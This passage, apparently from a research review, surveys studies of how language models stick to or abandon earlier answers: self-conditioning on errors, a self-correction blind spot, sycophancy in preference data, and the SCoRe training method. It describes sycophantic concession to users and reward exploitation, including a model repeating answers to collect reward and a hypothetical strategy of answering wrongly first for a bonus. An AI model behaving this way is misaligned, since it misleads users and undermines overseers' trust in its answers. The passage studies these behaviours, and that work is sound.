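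Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories with errors. Three models with over 200 billion parameters, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect in turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy dropped as the researchers added errors to it. Sinha and colleagues think that larger models are better at finding the most likely continuation of a text, and that when a text is full of mistakes, this continuation includes more mistakes.

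The earlier example with two kinds of author shows why. Suppose half of all writers get 1% of additions wrong and the other half get 20% wrong. Before reading anything, a predictor should expect an error with probability 0.105. After one error, the probability that the writer is a careless one is

(0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.952,

and the probability of another error is 0.952 × 0.20 + 0.048 × 0.01 = 0.191. One mistake has nearly doubled it. Self-conditioning therefore follows directly from imitation. It fits less well with a persona that keeps its word, since someone who stands by an earlier total has no reason to get the next addition wrong. A model could instead have taken on the persona of a careless person, but in this task that is hardly different from imitating careless text.

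Thinking models, which write out long reasoning before each reply, did not show the effect. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were as accurate in turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have led these models to produce correct results rather than likely continuations. They also suggest that earlier turns may influence the models less because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the conversation and they work through each turn afresh. The models' written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, and ordinary models did better when the researchers removed older turns from the conversation, which both support the second explanation. Reasoning alone did not prevent the effect, since models without that reinforcement learning still self-conditioned when asked to think step by step.

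Early replies can also distort a final answer when the user supplies the facts gradually. In Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, the tuned Qwen3-8B solved 90.2% of mathematics problems stated in a single prompt. It solved 87.4% when the researchers split each problem into pieces within one message, and 65.9% when the pieces arrived over several turns and the model replied to each. Spreading the pieces over a conversation therefore accounted for 21.5 of the 24.3 points lost.

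Lin and colleagues attribute the larger loss to what they call self-anchored drift, in which the model makes assumptions while facts are missing and still relies on them after the facts arrive. When they replaced the early replies with neutral acknowledgements of the same length, the model's predictions moved closer to those it made from the complete prompt, so the content of the replies mattered as well as the number of turns. Adding a wrong solution to the model's own turn reduced accuracy from 90.2% to 33.0%, while a hint from the user with the same wrong number reduced it only to 63.1%. Lin and colleagues warn that this difference is not a fair measure of authorship, because one condition supplied a solution and the other only a hint.

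### The same error in the user's turn and in the model's

Tsui put identical text in the model's own turn and in the user's message. His simplest example asks what 1 + 1 is and gives the answer as 3. When that answer appeared in the model's own turn, the model ended the turn without correcting it. It did correct the error when the user's message contained both the question and the answer, replying that the answer was 2 and explaining why.

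The benchmark has three sets of problems. The easiest has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. The next has 1,313 mathematical word problems, where GPT-4.1 changed one step of a correct solution so that it led to a wrong answer. The hardest has 448 mathematics problems with real errors made by other language models. A model succeeds if it reaches the correct final answer despite the error. Tsui then calculates

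blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's turn) / P(correct | error in the user's turn).

He sets the blind spot to zero if the model never corrects the user's error either. On the word problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached the right answer in 65.2% of cases when the error was in the user's turn and 1.9% when it was in its own. Its blind spot is therefore

1 − 0.019 / 0.652 = 0.971.

Across 14 tuned open models, the average blind spot was 64.5%, but the models varied widely. Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the trivial errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B, with thinking switched off, corrected 0.4%. Among commercial models, the blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

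The blind spot is a ratio, so it can make small differences look large. On the hardest set, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a blind spot of 0.889, not far below its value for word problems. But it corrected only 18.1% of those errors even when they were in the user's turn, so its correction rate was just 16 percentage points lower when they were in its own turn, compared with 63 points lower on the word problems.

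Besides who wrote the error, the two conditions differ in what the model has to do next. It must write a new reply when the error is in the user's turn, but when the error is in its own turn, it continues a reply that may already look finished, and the most likely next step is to stop. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate these differences, and he limits his claim to the effect of conversational role, not authorship.

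Earlier experiments give conflicting evidence on whether stopping could account for much of the gap. Ni's Qwen3.5-27B and Kumaran and colleagues' Gemma both began a new reply after seeing the earlier answer, but whom the answer was attributed to had a clear effect only on Gemma. A direct test would end the model's turn after the error and have the user say something neutral, such as "go on". If the model then corrected the error as often as it corrects a user's, a tendency to stick to its own words would not explain the blind spot.

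Training for agreeableness can't easily explain this gap. An agreeable model should accept the user's wrong answer, but the models corrected users more often than themselves. If agreeableness had an effect, it probably made the measured blind spot smaller.

### Models' own natural errors

An advantage of inserted errors is that the model can often solve the problem, whereas many of its natural errors occur on problems it can't solve. Tsui collected mistakes that three models had made and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own mistakes in the user's turn. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source of the problems. The blind-spot formula isn't informative here, because Tsui selected replies in which the model had not corrected itself, so its success rate in its own turn is zero by definition.

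Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model knew enough to catch. They are also uncertain. The lowest, 4.3%, comes from 138 mathematical errors and has a margin of error of 3.4 points. Some of the corrections may also be luck, since a model sometimes solves a problem on a second attempt without recognising what was wrong with the first. Ruling this out would also require asking the model the original question again without showing it the error.

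These rates are far below the 67% and 87% in Zhang and colleagues' study, but the two studies selected different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues chose questions that made models answer before reasoning, then asked about a single false claim. Tsui's natural errors mostly come from attempts to reason through a problem, and the model had to find the error in a whole solution. Consistency pressure probably explains a larger share of mistakes when the model answers first and reasons later.

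### The case for fine-tuning data as the cause

Tsui noticed that models used more correction words, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on", when the error was in the user's turn than when it was in their own. On the word problems, they used 179.5% more. He then counted these words in the data that developers use for supervised fine-tuning. In five ordinary collections, including OpenAssistant and the mixture for OLMo 2, the typical example contained none, and 95% of examples contained at most one. In two collections of text written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other.

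These counts are a rough measure, because reasoning examples are much longer and words like "but" and "however" often appear without correcting anything. s1K-1.1, another collection made for teaching models to reason, is an exception, since its typical example contained no correction words. Still, the gap between the ordinary collections and the two large reasoning collections is so wide that it seems very likely they really do differ in how often they contain corrections.

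Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections to test whether such data would reduce the blind spot. The fine-tuning cut it by 76.0% on average.

| Problems | Correct, error in user's turn: before | After | Correct, error in model's turn: before | After | Blind spot: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 79.7% | 67.8% | 13.6% | 61.9% | 0.829 | 0.088 |
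| Word problems | 65.2% | 55.6% | 1.9% | 36.3% | 0.971 | 0.347 |
| Harder mathematics | 18.1% | 29.5% | 2.0% | 23.2% | 0.889 | 0.212 |

Most of the reduction is real improvement, since the model corrected far more errors in its own turn on all three sets. On the first two sets, however, it also became worse at correcting the user's errors, which lowers the blind spot without any improvement in self-correction. If it had corrected the user's errors as often as before, its blind spot would have fallen to 0.443 instead of 0.347 on word problems, and to 0.223 instead of 0.088 on trivial questions.

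More than 98% of the training examples were not about mathematics, so the model can't have learned the answers or much about the subject. It may have learned to correct itself, as Tsui believes, or just to keep working after stating an answer, which would give it more chances to notice a mistake. He concludes from a control run that the corrections caused much of the improvement. But he acknowledges that the remaining solutions in that run still ruled out wrong multiple-choice options one by one, which is close to trying an answer and rejecting it.

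A second piece of evidence is that reasoning models had small blind spots, and sometimes negative ones, which means they did better when the error was in their own turn. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made by training a tuned Llama model on reasoning text, had a blind spot of 0.113 on the trivial questions, compared with 0.458 for the Llama model. On the other two sets, its blind spots were −0.031 and −0.05.

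### What the word "Wait" changes

Tsui also added "Wait" directly after the error in the model's turn and let the model continue. This reduced the average blind spot of the 14 models by 89.3%, more than fine-tuning did for Llama. Success on word problems rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% when the error was in the user's turn. Adding "But" raised it to 61.1%, and adding "However" raised it to 60.2%.

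The models therefore already had most of the ability they needed to correct their mistakes. The effect of "Wait" is easy to explain if models imitate text, because a writer who says "Wait" after a calculation has usually seen a problem with it. Tsui suggests that the effect relies on associations, learned in pretraining, between such words and rechecking. The effect is harder to explain if the model has a persona determined to stand by its answers, since a single word was enough to make the model give them up.

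But "Wait" also prevents the model from ending its turn. Tsui compared several correction words, all of which suggest that something is wrong. Testing a neutral phrase as well, such as "In other words", would show how much of the improvement comes from making the model continue. Every problem in the benchmark also begins with an error. About half of the trivial questions offer just two options, such as which of 1 and 2 is smaller, so a model could get them right by rejecting whatever it had just said. Testing the same words after correct answers would show whether they make models more accurate or only more likely to change their answers.

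### A direction for whose turn it is

Tsui then compared the internal states of two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, when the same error appeared in each place. He took the list of numbers at the last token of the error and averaged the difference over N problems:

d = (1/N) Σ [h(error in the model's turn) − h(error in the user's turn)].

Tsui calls d the conversational-role direction. It differs from Armstrong's commitment direction, which separates "Yes" from "No" within the model's own turn. The directions Tsui calculated from his three sets of problems were much more similar than chance would predict, at least from the middle layers onward, so they do not depend on a particular kind of problem.

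To test whether the direction affects correction, he subtracted multiples of it from the model's internal state while leaving the error in the model's own turn. This should make the state more like the one the model would have if the user had written the error. In Llama, success on the word problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8% when he subtracted three times the direction, and to 31.4% when he subtracted five times. Subtracting a random direction of the same size never raised success above 2.8%, and adding the original direction reduced it almost to zero. The direction from the word problems also worked on the other two sets in Llama, and on the harder mathematics in Qwen.

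This is good evidence that the model's representation of the turn influences whether it corrects an error. It explains only part of the gap, since Llama's success rate on the user's errors was 65.2%. The direction may also represent something simpler than authorship. At the strongest setting, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new model turn before making its correction, as if replying to its own text. This would be expected if the direction mainly caused the model to begin a new reply instead of finishing the old one.

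Adding the word "Wait" also makes a model correct itself, but it seems to work largely independently of changing the apparent speaker. On average, it moved the internal state by only 0.09 times the role direction in Llama and 0.01 times in Qwen, far too little to explain its effect.

### Whether missing corrections are the cause

Tsui concludes that the blind spot comes from training, specifically from post-training data that lack corrections. The fine-tuning experiment shows that adding corrections reduces the blind spot, but this does not establish its cause. As with Zhuang and colleagues' fine-tuning, data can remove a habit even if their absence did not cause it.

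To show that post-training causes the blind spot, one would have to measure it before post-training. The models that the paper calls "base models" in its comparisons are already tuned. They include Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3 with thinking switched off. According to the appendix, all 14 models in the main experiment are tuned too. A plain-text dialogue or a worked solution by a single author would test a model without post-training more fairly than a chat template would.

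Pretraining text may also contain few corrections. Writers and editors remove most mistakes from books and articles before publication, so readers rarely see a correction being made. Forum discussions contain more corrections, but often one person is correcting another. A model that learned from such text would continue past its own error but object to someone else's, which is the pattern Tsui found. He writes that human-generated data in general lack examples of making an error and then correcting it, which would include pretraining text. But he counted correction words only in post-training data, so his counts don't show whether pretraining text has more of them.

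The strongest evidence for post-training is a comparison that the label "base model" obscures. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from the same pretrained model that Meta turned into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but fine-tuned it on 600,000 reasoning examples instead. When the error was in the model's own turn, the DeepSeek version solved 59.9% of the word problems and Meta's version solved 1.9%. Because the two share their pretraining, post-training must have produced this difference. Meta's post-training may have created the blind spot, or pretraining may have created it and DeepSeek's post-training removed most of it. The DeepSeek version still had a blind spot of 0.49 on the trivial questions.

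The developers of the Qwen3 models trained each of them to answer both with and without thinking. When the error was in its own turn, Qwen3-14B succeeded in 11.7% of cases with thinking switched off and 84.3% with it switched on, on average across the three sets. The model had plainly learned to correct itself, but did so mainly when writing the kind of text in which corrections are common. A simple lack of examples therefore does not explain the Qwen3 results either.

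Tsui's explanation, that the chat template puts the model into separate modes, is reasonable, but it looks more like imitation on a smaller scale than a trained preference for steadiness. If the example replies in supervised fine-tuning are polished and free of mistakes, the model will continue to the end without correcting itself, even if training never rewards it for defending an answer. The persona explanation can also account for the two modes if the model writes as a confident assistant in one and as someone thinking aloud in the other. The experiment gives no reason to prefer either account.

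### Training on artificial mistakes

If the only problem were that training text lacks corrections, adding some should fix it. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues proposed training on examples in which a wrong solution is followed by an apology and the right answer. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using three small tuned models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving four-by-four Sudoku puzzles.

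They trained one version of each model on correct solutions only. For the other version, they inserted one to four errors into a fifth of the solutions and followed each error with the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They trained this version to produce the admission and the correction but not the error, so that it would learn to recover from mistakes without learning to make them.

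The added errors helped very little. On multiplication, the models gained little or nothing. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 improved by roughly 10%, while Gemma 3 did not improve.

To find out why, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off just after the first error and let the models continue. Some errors were artificial, produced by the same process as in training, and others were natural, made by the version trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the artificial errors but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of the artificial errors and 20% of the natural ones. Qwen2.5 did better on multiplication, at 100% and 78%, but it corrected only 40% of the natural errors and sometimes wrote that it had made a mistake and then repeated it.

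The artificial multiplication errors looked realistic. In 10,000 attempts for each case, the process that generated them reproduced at least 95% of the natural errors digit for digit. But the researchers inserted the artificial errors at random places, where the model would usually have known the right step and the wrong one would stand out. A natural error occurs where a similar model goes wrong, so the wrong step may look right. Wu and colleagues also considered whether the models failed because checking a step was as hard as working it out, but the method failed even where checking was much easier.

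This result is a reason for caution about Tsui's fine-tuning experiment, because the errors he used to test the fine-tuned model came from simple rules, GPT-4.1 or other models' solutions, not from the model itself. He reports the test on natural errors only for models that had not received the extra training. His training examples do have one advantage over random errors, since reasoning models wrote them while trying to solve problems. It is still unknown whether they help Llama catch its own mistakes.

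Wu and colleagues think the mismatch helps explain why reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts, has been better at producing self-correction. Lin and colleagues also trained a model on its own outputs, but without rewards. Their model, Qwen3-8B, answered a problem after the user had supplied it in pieces over a conversation. A frozen copy, which was given the complete problem in a single prompt, scored each token of that answer, and training moved the first model's probabilities towards those of the copy. Accuracy on such conversations rose from 65.9% to 82.5%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same conversations left accuracy at 65.9%, although it helped on other tasks, such as writing code and database queries.

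Douglas and colleagues' argument about models that treat their own guesses as evidence would predict this kind of improvement, because the model trains on what follows from its own earlier text. After this training, a wrong solution in the model's own turn hardly affected its accuracy, which was 89.3% instead of 33.0%. But the model also resisted the user's wrong hint better, at 88.3% instead of 63.1%. It may have learned to rely on the stated problem and ignore misleading answers from anyone, which would reduce consistency pressure without making the model treat its own text as less reliable.

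## What post-training rewards: agreement, steadiness or revision

A model that has made a claim can keep it, drop it because the user disagrees, or drop it because it is wrong. Post-training could reward any of these, and the incentive explanations of consistency pressure depend on which one it rewards. Human preference data mildly favour agreement with the user. The main studies of these data did not test whether raters also like an assistant that stands by its earlier claims. The clearest case of a reward producing steadiness comes from an attempt to teach a model to revise its answers. The model earned its reward for a correct second attempt at a problem, and it learned to make a good first attempt and then leave it unchanged.

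### Agreement in preference data

In 2023, assistants gave way to users easily. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants factual questions and replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, users suggested a wrong answer while saying they were really not sure of it. This lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

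Developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues examined such feedback. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how well each feature predicted the crowdworkers' choices with the others held equal. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

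"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the preference model behind Claude 2, which stood in for human raters during training. Optimising replies more strongly for its approval increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies gave less truthful results than doing the same after adding a request for truthful replies to the preference model's input. Without that request, the preference model apparently sometimes scored agreeable replies above more truthful ones.

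Agreement is not always a fault, however, since users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took this into account in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, which examined three collections of human preferences: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, which contains votes from users of a public website who compare replies from different models; and Community Alignment, in which annotators in five countries chose among four replies. They had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid and score each reply from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). In two checks, its judgements matched human ones in 92% and 93% of cases.

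| Collection | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | More agreeable reply wins, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points | 52% |

The preference was often strongest where the user deserved agreement. For valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. But the preference was not always weaker where the user was wrong. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that raters generally like agreement and so teach models to flatter.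 Their gaps are raw comparisons, so even the modest preference in the table may partly reflect other qualities that go with agreement, such as friendliness.

A weak preference among raters can still have a strong effect on a model. In a common recipe, a preference model assigns rewards so that the difference between two of them equals the log-odds of a rater choosing one reply over the other. For HH-RLHF, the more agreeable reply would have an advantage of ln(35.5/24.9) = 0.355. Reinforcement learning then raises the reward, while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting point. If two replies differ only in agreement, the best policy under this objective has

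odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × exp(0.355/β).

A model that agreed half the time before training would agree 59% of the time with β = 1 and 97% with β = 0.1. Real replies also differ in qualities that raters care about more, which may be why stronger optimisation had mixed effects in Sharma and colleagues' experiment. The same arithmetic applies to steadiness. If raters slightly prefer assistants that stand by their answers, training could turn that preference into a strong habit, even if the preference hardly shows in the data.

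Language models can also rate replies by following written grading instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, including empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make such a judge favour sycophantic replies. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, using grading instructions that emphasised a value and, separately, instructions that suppressed it. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained with the emphasised values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. Among values picked at random, some raised agreement and others lowered it. The effect is small and depends on values selected to produce it, but it shows that changing the reward alone can make a model more agreeable.

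All these results concern claims made by the user. They give some support to one half of the agreeableness explanation, that consistency pressure falls when the user objects, but no evidence about a reward for steadiness. Measuring such a reward would require pairs of replies, one keeping the assistant's earlier claim and the other withdrawing it, with separate results for true and false claims.

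### How often current models give way

Models from 2026 rarely abandon a correct answer to a simple factual question when a user disputes it. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 200 questions with reasoning switched off. Each conversation began with the question alone. The user then pushed one answer or opinion for three turns, either simply repeating it or adding a fallacy or emotional appeal. On questions with a known answer, the user always pushed a wrong one. The table shows how often the model's last reply accepted the user's position, excluding conversations in which its first reply already accepted it.

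| What the user pushed | Accepted in the last reply |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a factual question | 1.3% |
| Wrong answer to a logic puzzle, one clue enough to refute it | 6.4% |
| Wrong answer to a logic puzzle, 4 to 16 clues needed | 29.7% |
| Exact value for something unknowable | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy question | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the differences to how hard the claim is to check and whether training has given the model a rule against accepting it. The wording of the pressure made little difference. Plain repetition succeeded in 15.0% of conversations, compared with 13.2% for emotional appeals and 12.9% for fallacies.

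Most concessions on the harder puzzles came from models that could not reliably solve them. Models conceded in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could not reliably solve, compared with 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could. A model without a solution has little reason to favor its own guess over a confident user's, so conceding is not necessarily sycophancy. If training had simply rewarded agreement, models should have conceded far more often on the puzzles they could solve. The results on personal choices fit a reward for agreeableness better, although the model's first reply may have been neutral, leaving it no position to abandon.

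The low rate for facts is not evidence of consistency pressure, because the user's answer was always wrong. A model that ignored its first reply and worked out the answer again would have resisted just as well. A test for consistency pressure must start the model from a wrong answer and have the user push the right one. Ni ran such a test and found that replaying Qwen3.5-27B's own wrong answer made the model much harder to correct.

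The timing of the concessions is more suggestive of consistency pressure. Of those still in place at the end, 84.0% first appeared after the first push and only 6.6% after the third. Having refused to concede once may make a model more likely to refuse again. But the conversations with no concession after the first push are mostly ones in which the model knows the answer or has a rule to follow, so it would probably have resisted a second push anyway.

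Models also do not always stick to a concession. Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed the user's personal choice in 85% of conversations while the user sounded joyful, but in only 30% one turn later, when the user's mood had turned to despair. When users had been in despair from the start, it endorsed the choice in 72% of conversations at that same turn. The user was still pushing the same choice, so neither consistency with its previous reply nor simple agreement with the user explains the reversal. The change of mood probably gave the model a new reason to doubt the choice.

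Yang and colleagues ran two of the models again with maximum reasoning. On the first attempt, Claude Sonnet 5 now solved every hard puzzle it finished, up from 69.9%, and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 98.1%, up from 24.4%. Neither accepted any wrong answers to puzzles or systems of equations. Before, Claude had accepted 19.2% of the wrong answers on hard puzzles and Luna 12.5%. The comparison somewhat overstates Claude's improvement, because many of its replies on the largest puzzles ran past the length limit. In conversations that it finished in both settings, its acceptance rate fell by 7.8 points. Reasoning had much less effect on personal choices, where Claude's endorsements fell from 44.2% to 25.2% and Luna's stayed near 90%. The models seem to have rejected the wrong answers because they could now find the right ones, which would not require any greater attachment to what they had said.

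However, not all reasoning models are steady. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged models' correct answers with eight objections in random order. The objections included "Are you sure?", an insult, an appeal to expertise and the suggestion of a specific wrong answer. On their main measure, which penalises early changes most, eight of the nine reasoning models, all but Claude 4.5, were steadier than GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before replying.

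The nine models differed greatly. GPT-OSS-120B changed its answer at least once on 30 of 621 questions (5%), DeepSeek-R1 on 260 of 643 (40%) and Claude 4.5 on 347 of 664 (52%). Many of these changes were temporary. In half of Claude's cases, it gave a wrong answer for at least two rounds and then returned to the right one.

Li and colleagues note that several models were more accurate during the objections than on their first answers, and suggest that the models recovered from errors. But the models faced objections only on questions they had first answered correctly, so the two accuracy figures cover different sets of questions. The comparison with GPT-4o is also weaker evidence about reasoning than Yang and colleagues' comparison of two settings of one model, because GPT-4o differs from the other models in many other ways. DeepSeek-R1 is the most informative case for the incentive explanations.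 Its developers relied heavily on outcome-based reinforcement learning, and it still often gave way to objections, so that kind of training does not guarantee a steady model.

### A stated opinion inside Llama, before and after tuning

If post-training makes models more agreeable, it could do so by building new components or by strengthening existing ones. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* compares the two possibilities in Llama-3.1-8B, using multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and engineering. The model answers these correctly on their own but switches to a wrong option when the prompt endorses it. The researchers run each question with and without the endorsement. They then copy the output of one attention head from the clean run into the misled run and measure how much of the shift this undoes:

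effect = (Δ patched − Δ misled) / (Δ clean − Δ misled),

where Δ is the log-odds of the right answer against the wrong one. An effect of 1 means that changing this one head restores the original preference completely.

Of the heads with large effects, those in the first half of the network carry the stated opinion, and those in the second half retrieve the answer. Seven of the ten strongest early heads are the same in the base and tuned models, as are nine of the ten strongest late heads. The late heads have almost identical effects before and after tuning. The ten early heads that are strongest in the tuned model have an average effect of 0.116 there, compared with 0.051 in the base model. Tuning therefore seems to have strengthened the opinion heads and barely changed answer retrieval.

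Each effect is a share of the total shift, so the doubling doesn't mean that the tuned model gives way twice as often. Choosing the heads that are strongest after tuning also exaggerates their growth, because some of them rank high partly by chance. Across all early heads, the effect grew by about a third.

In the tuned model's prompt, the opinion comes from the user, so the result applies to the model's own statements only by analogy. The base model's prompt is closer to the case of a model responding to its own earlier statements. It had no turn markers, and the researchers placed a bare sentence such as "The answer is (B)" just before the words the model had to complete, "The answer is (". A text predictor could easily assume that one author wrote both, and the effect would then be consistency pressure or plain copying. The researchers showed that the opinion heads are not ordinary induction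 heads, but only in the tuned model. The two models also differ in both training and apparent speaker, because the tuned model still saw the sentence inside a chat template.

In another of their experiments, the user challenges an answer the model has already given. When the user proposes a different answer, eight of the ten strongest early heads are the same as before. When the user only says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", four are the same. Several of the others carry information about the model's first answer and appear to suppress that answer. Giving up its own answer seems to involve partly different components from adopting the user's. The comparison with the base model did not include these heads. Looking for them there would show whether post-training creates a way of retracting an answer or only strengthens an existing one.

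### A reward for being right that discouraged revision

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a model to fix its own mistakes without outside help. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a tuned model from Google, solve mathematics problems, then told it that each solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any error and rewrite the solution. They gave the same instruction whether the solution was right or wrong. Before any further training, accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. The model changed 15.8% of all answers from right to wrong and only 4.6% from wrong to right.

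Kumar and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, rewarding a correct second attempt. Accuracy rose on both attempts, since the same model writes both, but the second did not become more accurate than the first. The model quickly learned to leave its answer unchanged much of the time. The reward had no term for consistency, but it was the same for repairing a bad first attempt as for repeating a good one. The model could already answer directly, so answering well and then repeating the answer was probably easier to learn. That strategy does not correct any mistakes on new problems, where the first attempt is more often wrong.

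Their method, SCoRe, avoids this in two stages. The first stage again rewards a correct second attempt, but a strong penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The model can't earn much by improving its first attempt, so it has to learn to correct that attempt in the second. In the second stage, the two attempts earn rewards r₁ and r₂, each 1 if the attempt is correct and 0 if not. The second attempt also earns a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), with α ideally above 1. Leaving aside the penalties that keep the model near its starting point, the total rewards are as follows.

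| First attempt, second attempt | Reward for the second attempt only | SCoRe, second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong, right | 1 | 1 + α |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right, wrong | 0 | 1 − α |

When α is above 1, the total reward is higher for correcting a wrong answer than for being right twice, and lower for changing a right answer to a wrong one than for being wrong twice. A model could in theory exploit this by giving a wrong answer first and then correcting it. This does not seem to have happened, because first-attempt accuracy rose to 60.0%. Second-attempt accuracy reached 64.4%.

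| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Training the model to revise its answers improved the net effect of a second attempt on accuracy by 15.6 percentage points, from −11.2 to +4.4, mainly by teaching it when not to revise. Only 1.2 of these points came from correcting more wrong answers, and the other 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The trained model had fewer wrong answers left to correct, but the share it corrected still rose only from about 10% to 14.5%.

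Both parts of the design contributed. Without the first stage, the second attempt was only 2.2 points better than the first, and without the bonus it was 2.6 points better. A version trained only on single attempts scored 61.8% on its first attempt and 59.4% on its second, a much smaller drop than the original model's. Ordinary outcome-based reinforcement learning may therefore make models steadier even without training them to revise, although the net loss doesn't show how often the model changed its answer.

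Supervised fine-tuning could also produce steadiness. One fine-tuned model learned from example corrections and from pairs in which both attempts were right. It scored 55.0% on both its first and second attempts, and no answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

These results qualify the expectation that outcome-based reinforcement learning favours dropping a wrong step. It should do so within a single attempt, because the model still has to reach a correct result. Across two attempts, the model can get just as much reward by avoiding the mistake in the first place. A reward can therefore produce steadiness even if nobody prefers a steady assistant, depending on how training divides the work into attempts.

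It is less certain that this steadiness is consistency pressure. The model may repeat its answer because it would reach the same one anyway, in which case it is not responding to its earlier text. If training instead taught it to copy its first attempt, it would also keep a wrong solution inserted by the experimenter, even on a problem it could solve. Running that test on the model rewarded only for its second attempt would show which of these it had learned. Gemini 1.5 Flash had also been through post-training before the experiment, and it was then too ready to revise. The experiment shows what a reward can do, but not where the consistency pressure in other models came from.

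### Base and tuned models across separate prompts

Several studies that compare how consistently base and tuned models answer questions asked separately seem to disagree. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found base models more consistent. They used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, such as euthanasia and women's rights, and reviewed them. They then compared each model's answers across related questions on the same topic. Their measure of inconsistency is 0 when the probability a model gives each option stays the same across questions, and about 0.46 when the model completely reverses its position.

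The base version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters averaged 0.12 on American topics, the tuned version 0.19 and human participants 0.29. The tuned model's scores varied more across topics, from 0 to 0.45, while the base model's ranged from 0.07 to 0.20. Most tuned models were also less consistent across paraphrases of a question, though Llama 3 was an exception.

The measure may favour base models because it compares probabilities as well as final choices. It builds on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which for two answers with mirrored probabilities p and 1 − p is

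D = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Suppose a model supports a policy with probability 0.6 in one question and 0.4 in a related one. Its preferred answer has changed, but D is only 0.03. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.05, the preferred answer would change in the same way, but D would be 0.71. A base model that is unsure of everything would therefore score as very consistent. The narrow range of scores for base Llama 3 would fit this, although Moore and colleagues do not draw that conclusion.

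Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024), in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, found nearly the opposite with factual questions. They compared Meta's original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with ten versions given supervised fine-tuning on different datasets. One test measured accuracy on a general knowledge exam under three wordings of the instructions. The gap between the best and worst wording was 1.6 percentage points for the base model and between 0.2 and 1.1 for the tuned versions.

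In a test of factual recall, Fierro and colleagues counted how often the model's top answer stayed the same across paraphrases, such as "X was born in Y" and "X is originally from Y". The base model was consistent in 81.9% of cases and the ten tuned versions in 80.5% to 84.8%. Only six of the ten beat the base model by more than 1.4 points, the amount its own score varied with the surrounding prompt. Fierro and colleagues trace the improvement mainly to better recall of facts about the subject of the question. They gave the base and tuned models different prompts, because the two kinds are designed for different input, so some of the difference may come from the prompts.

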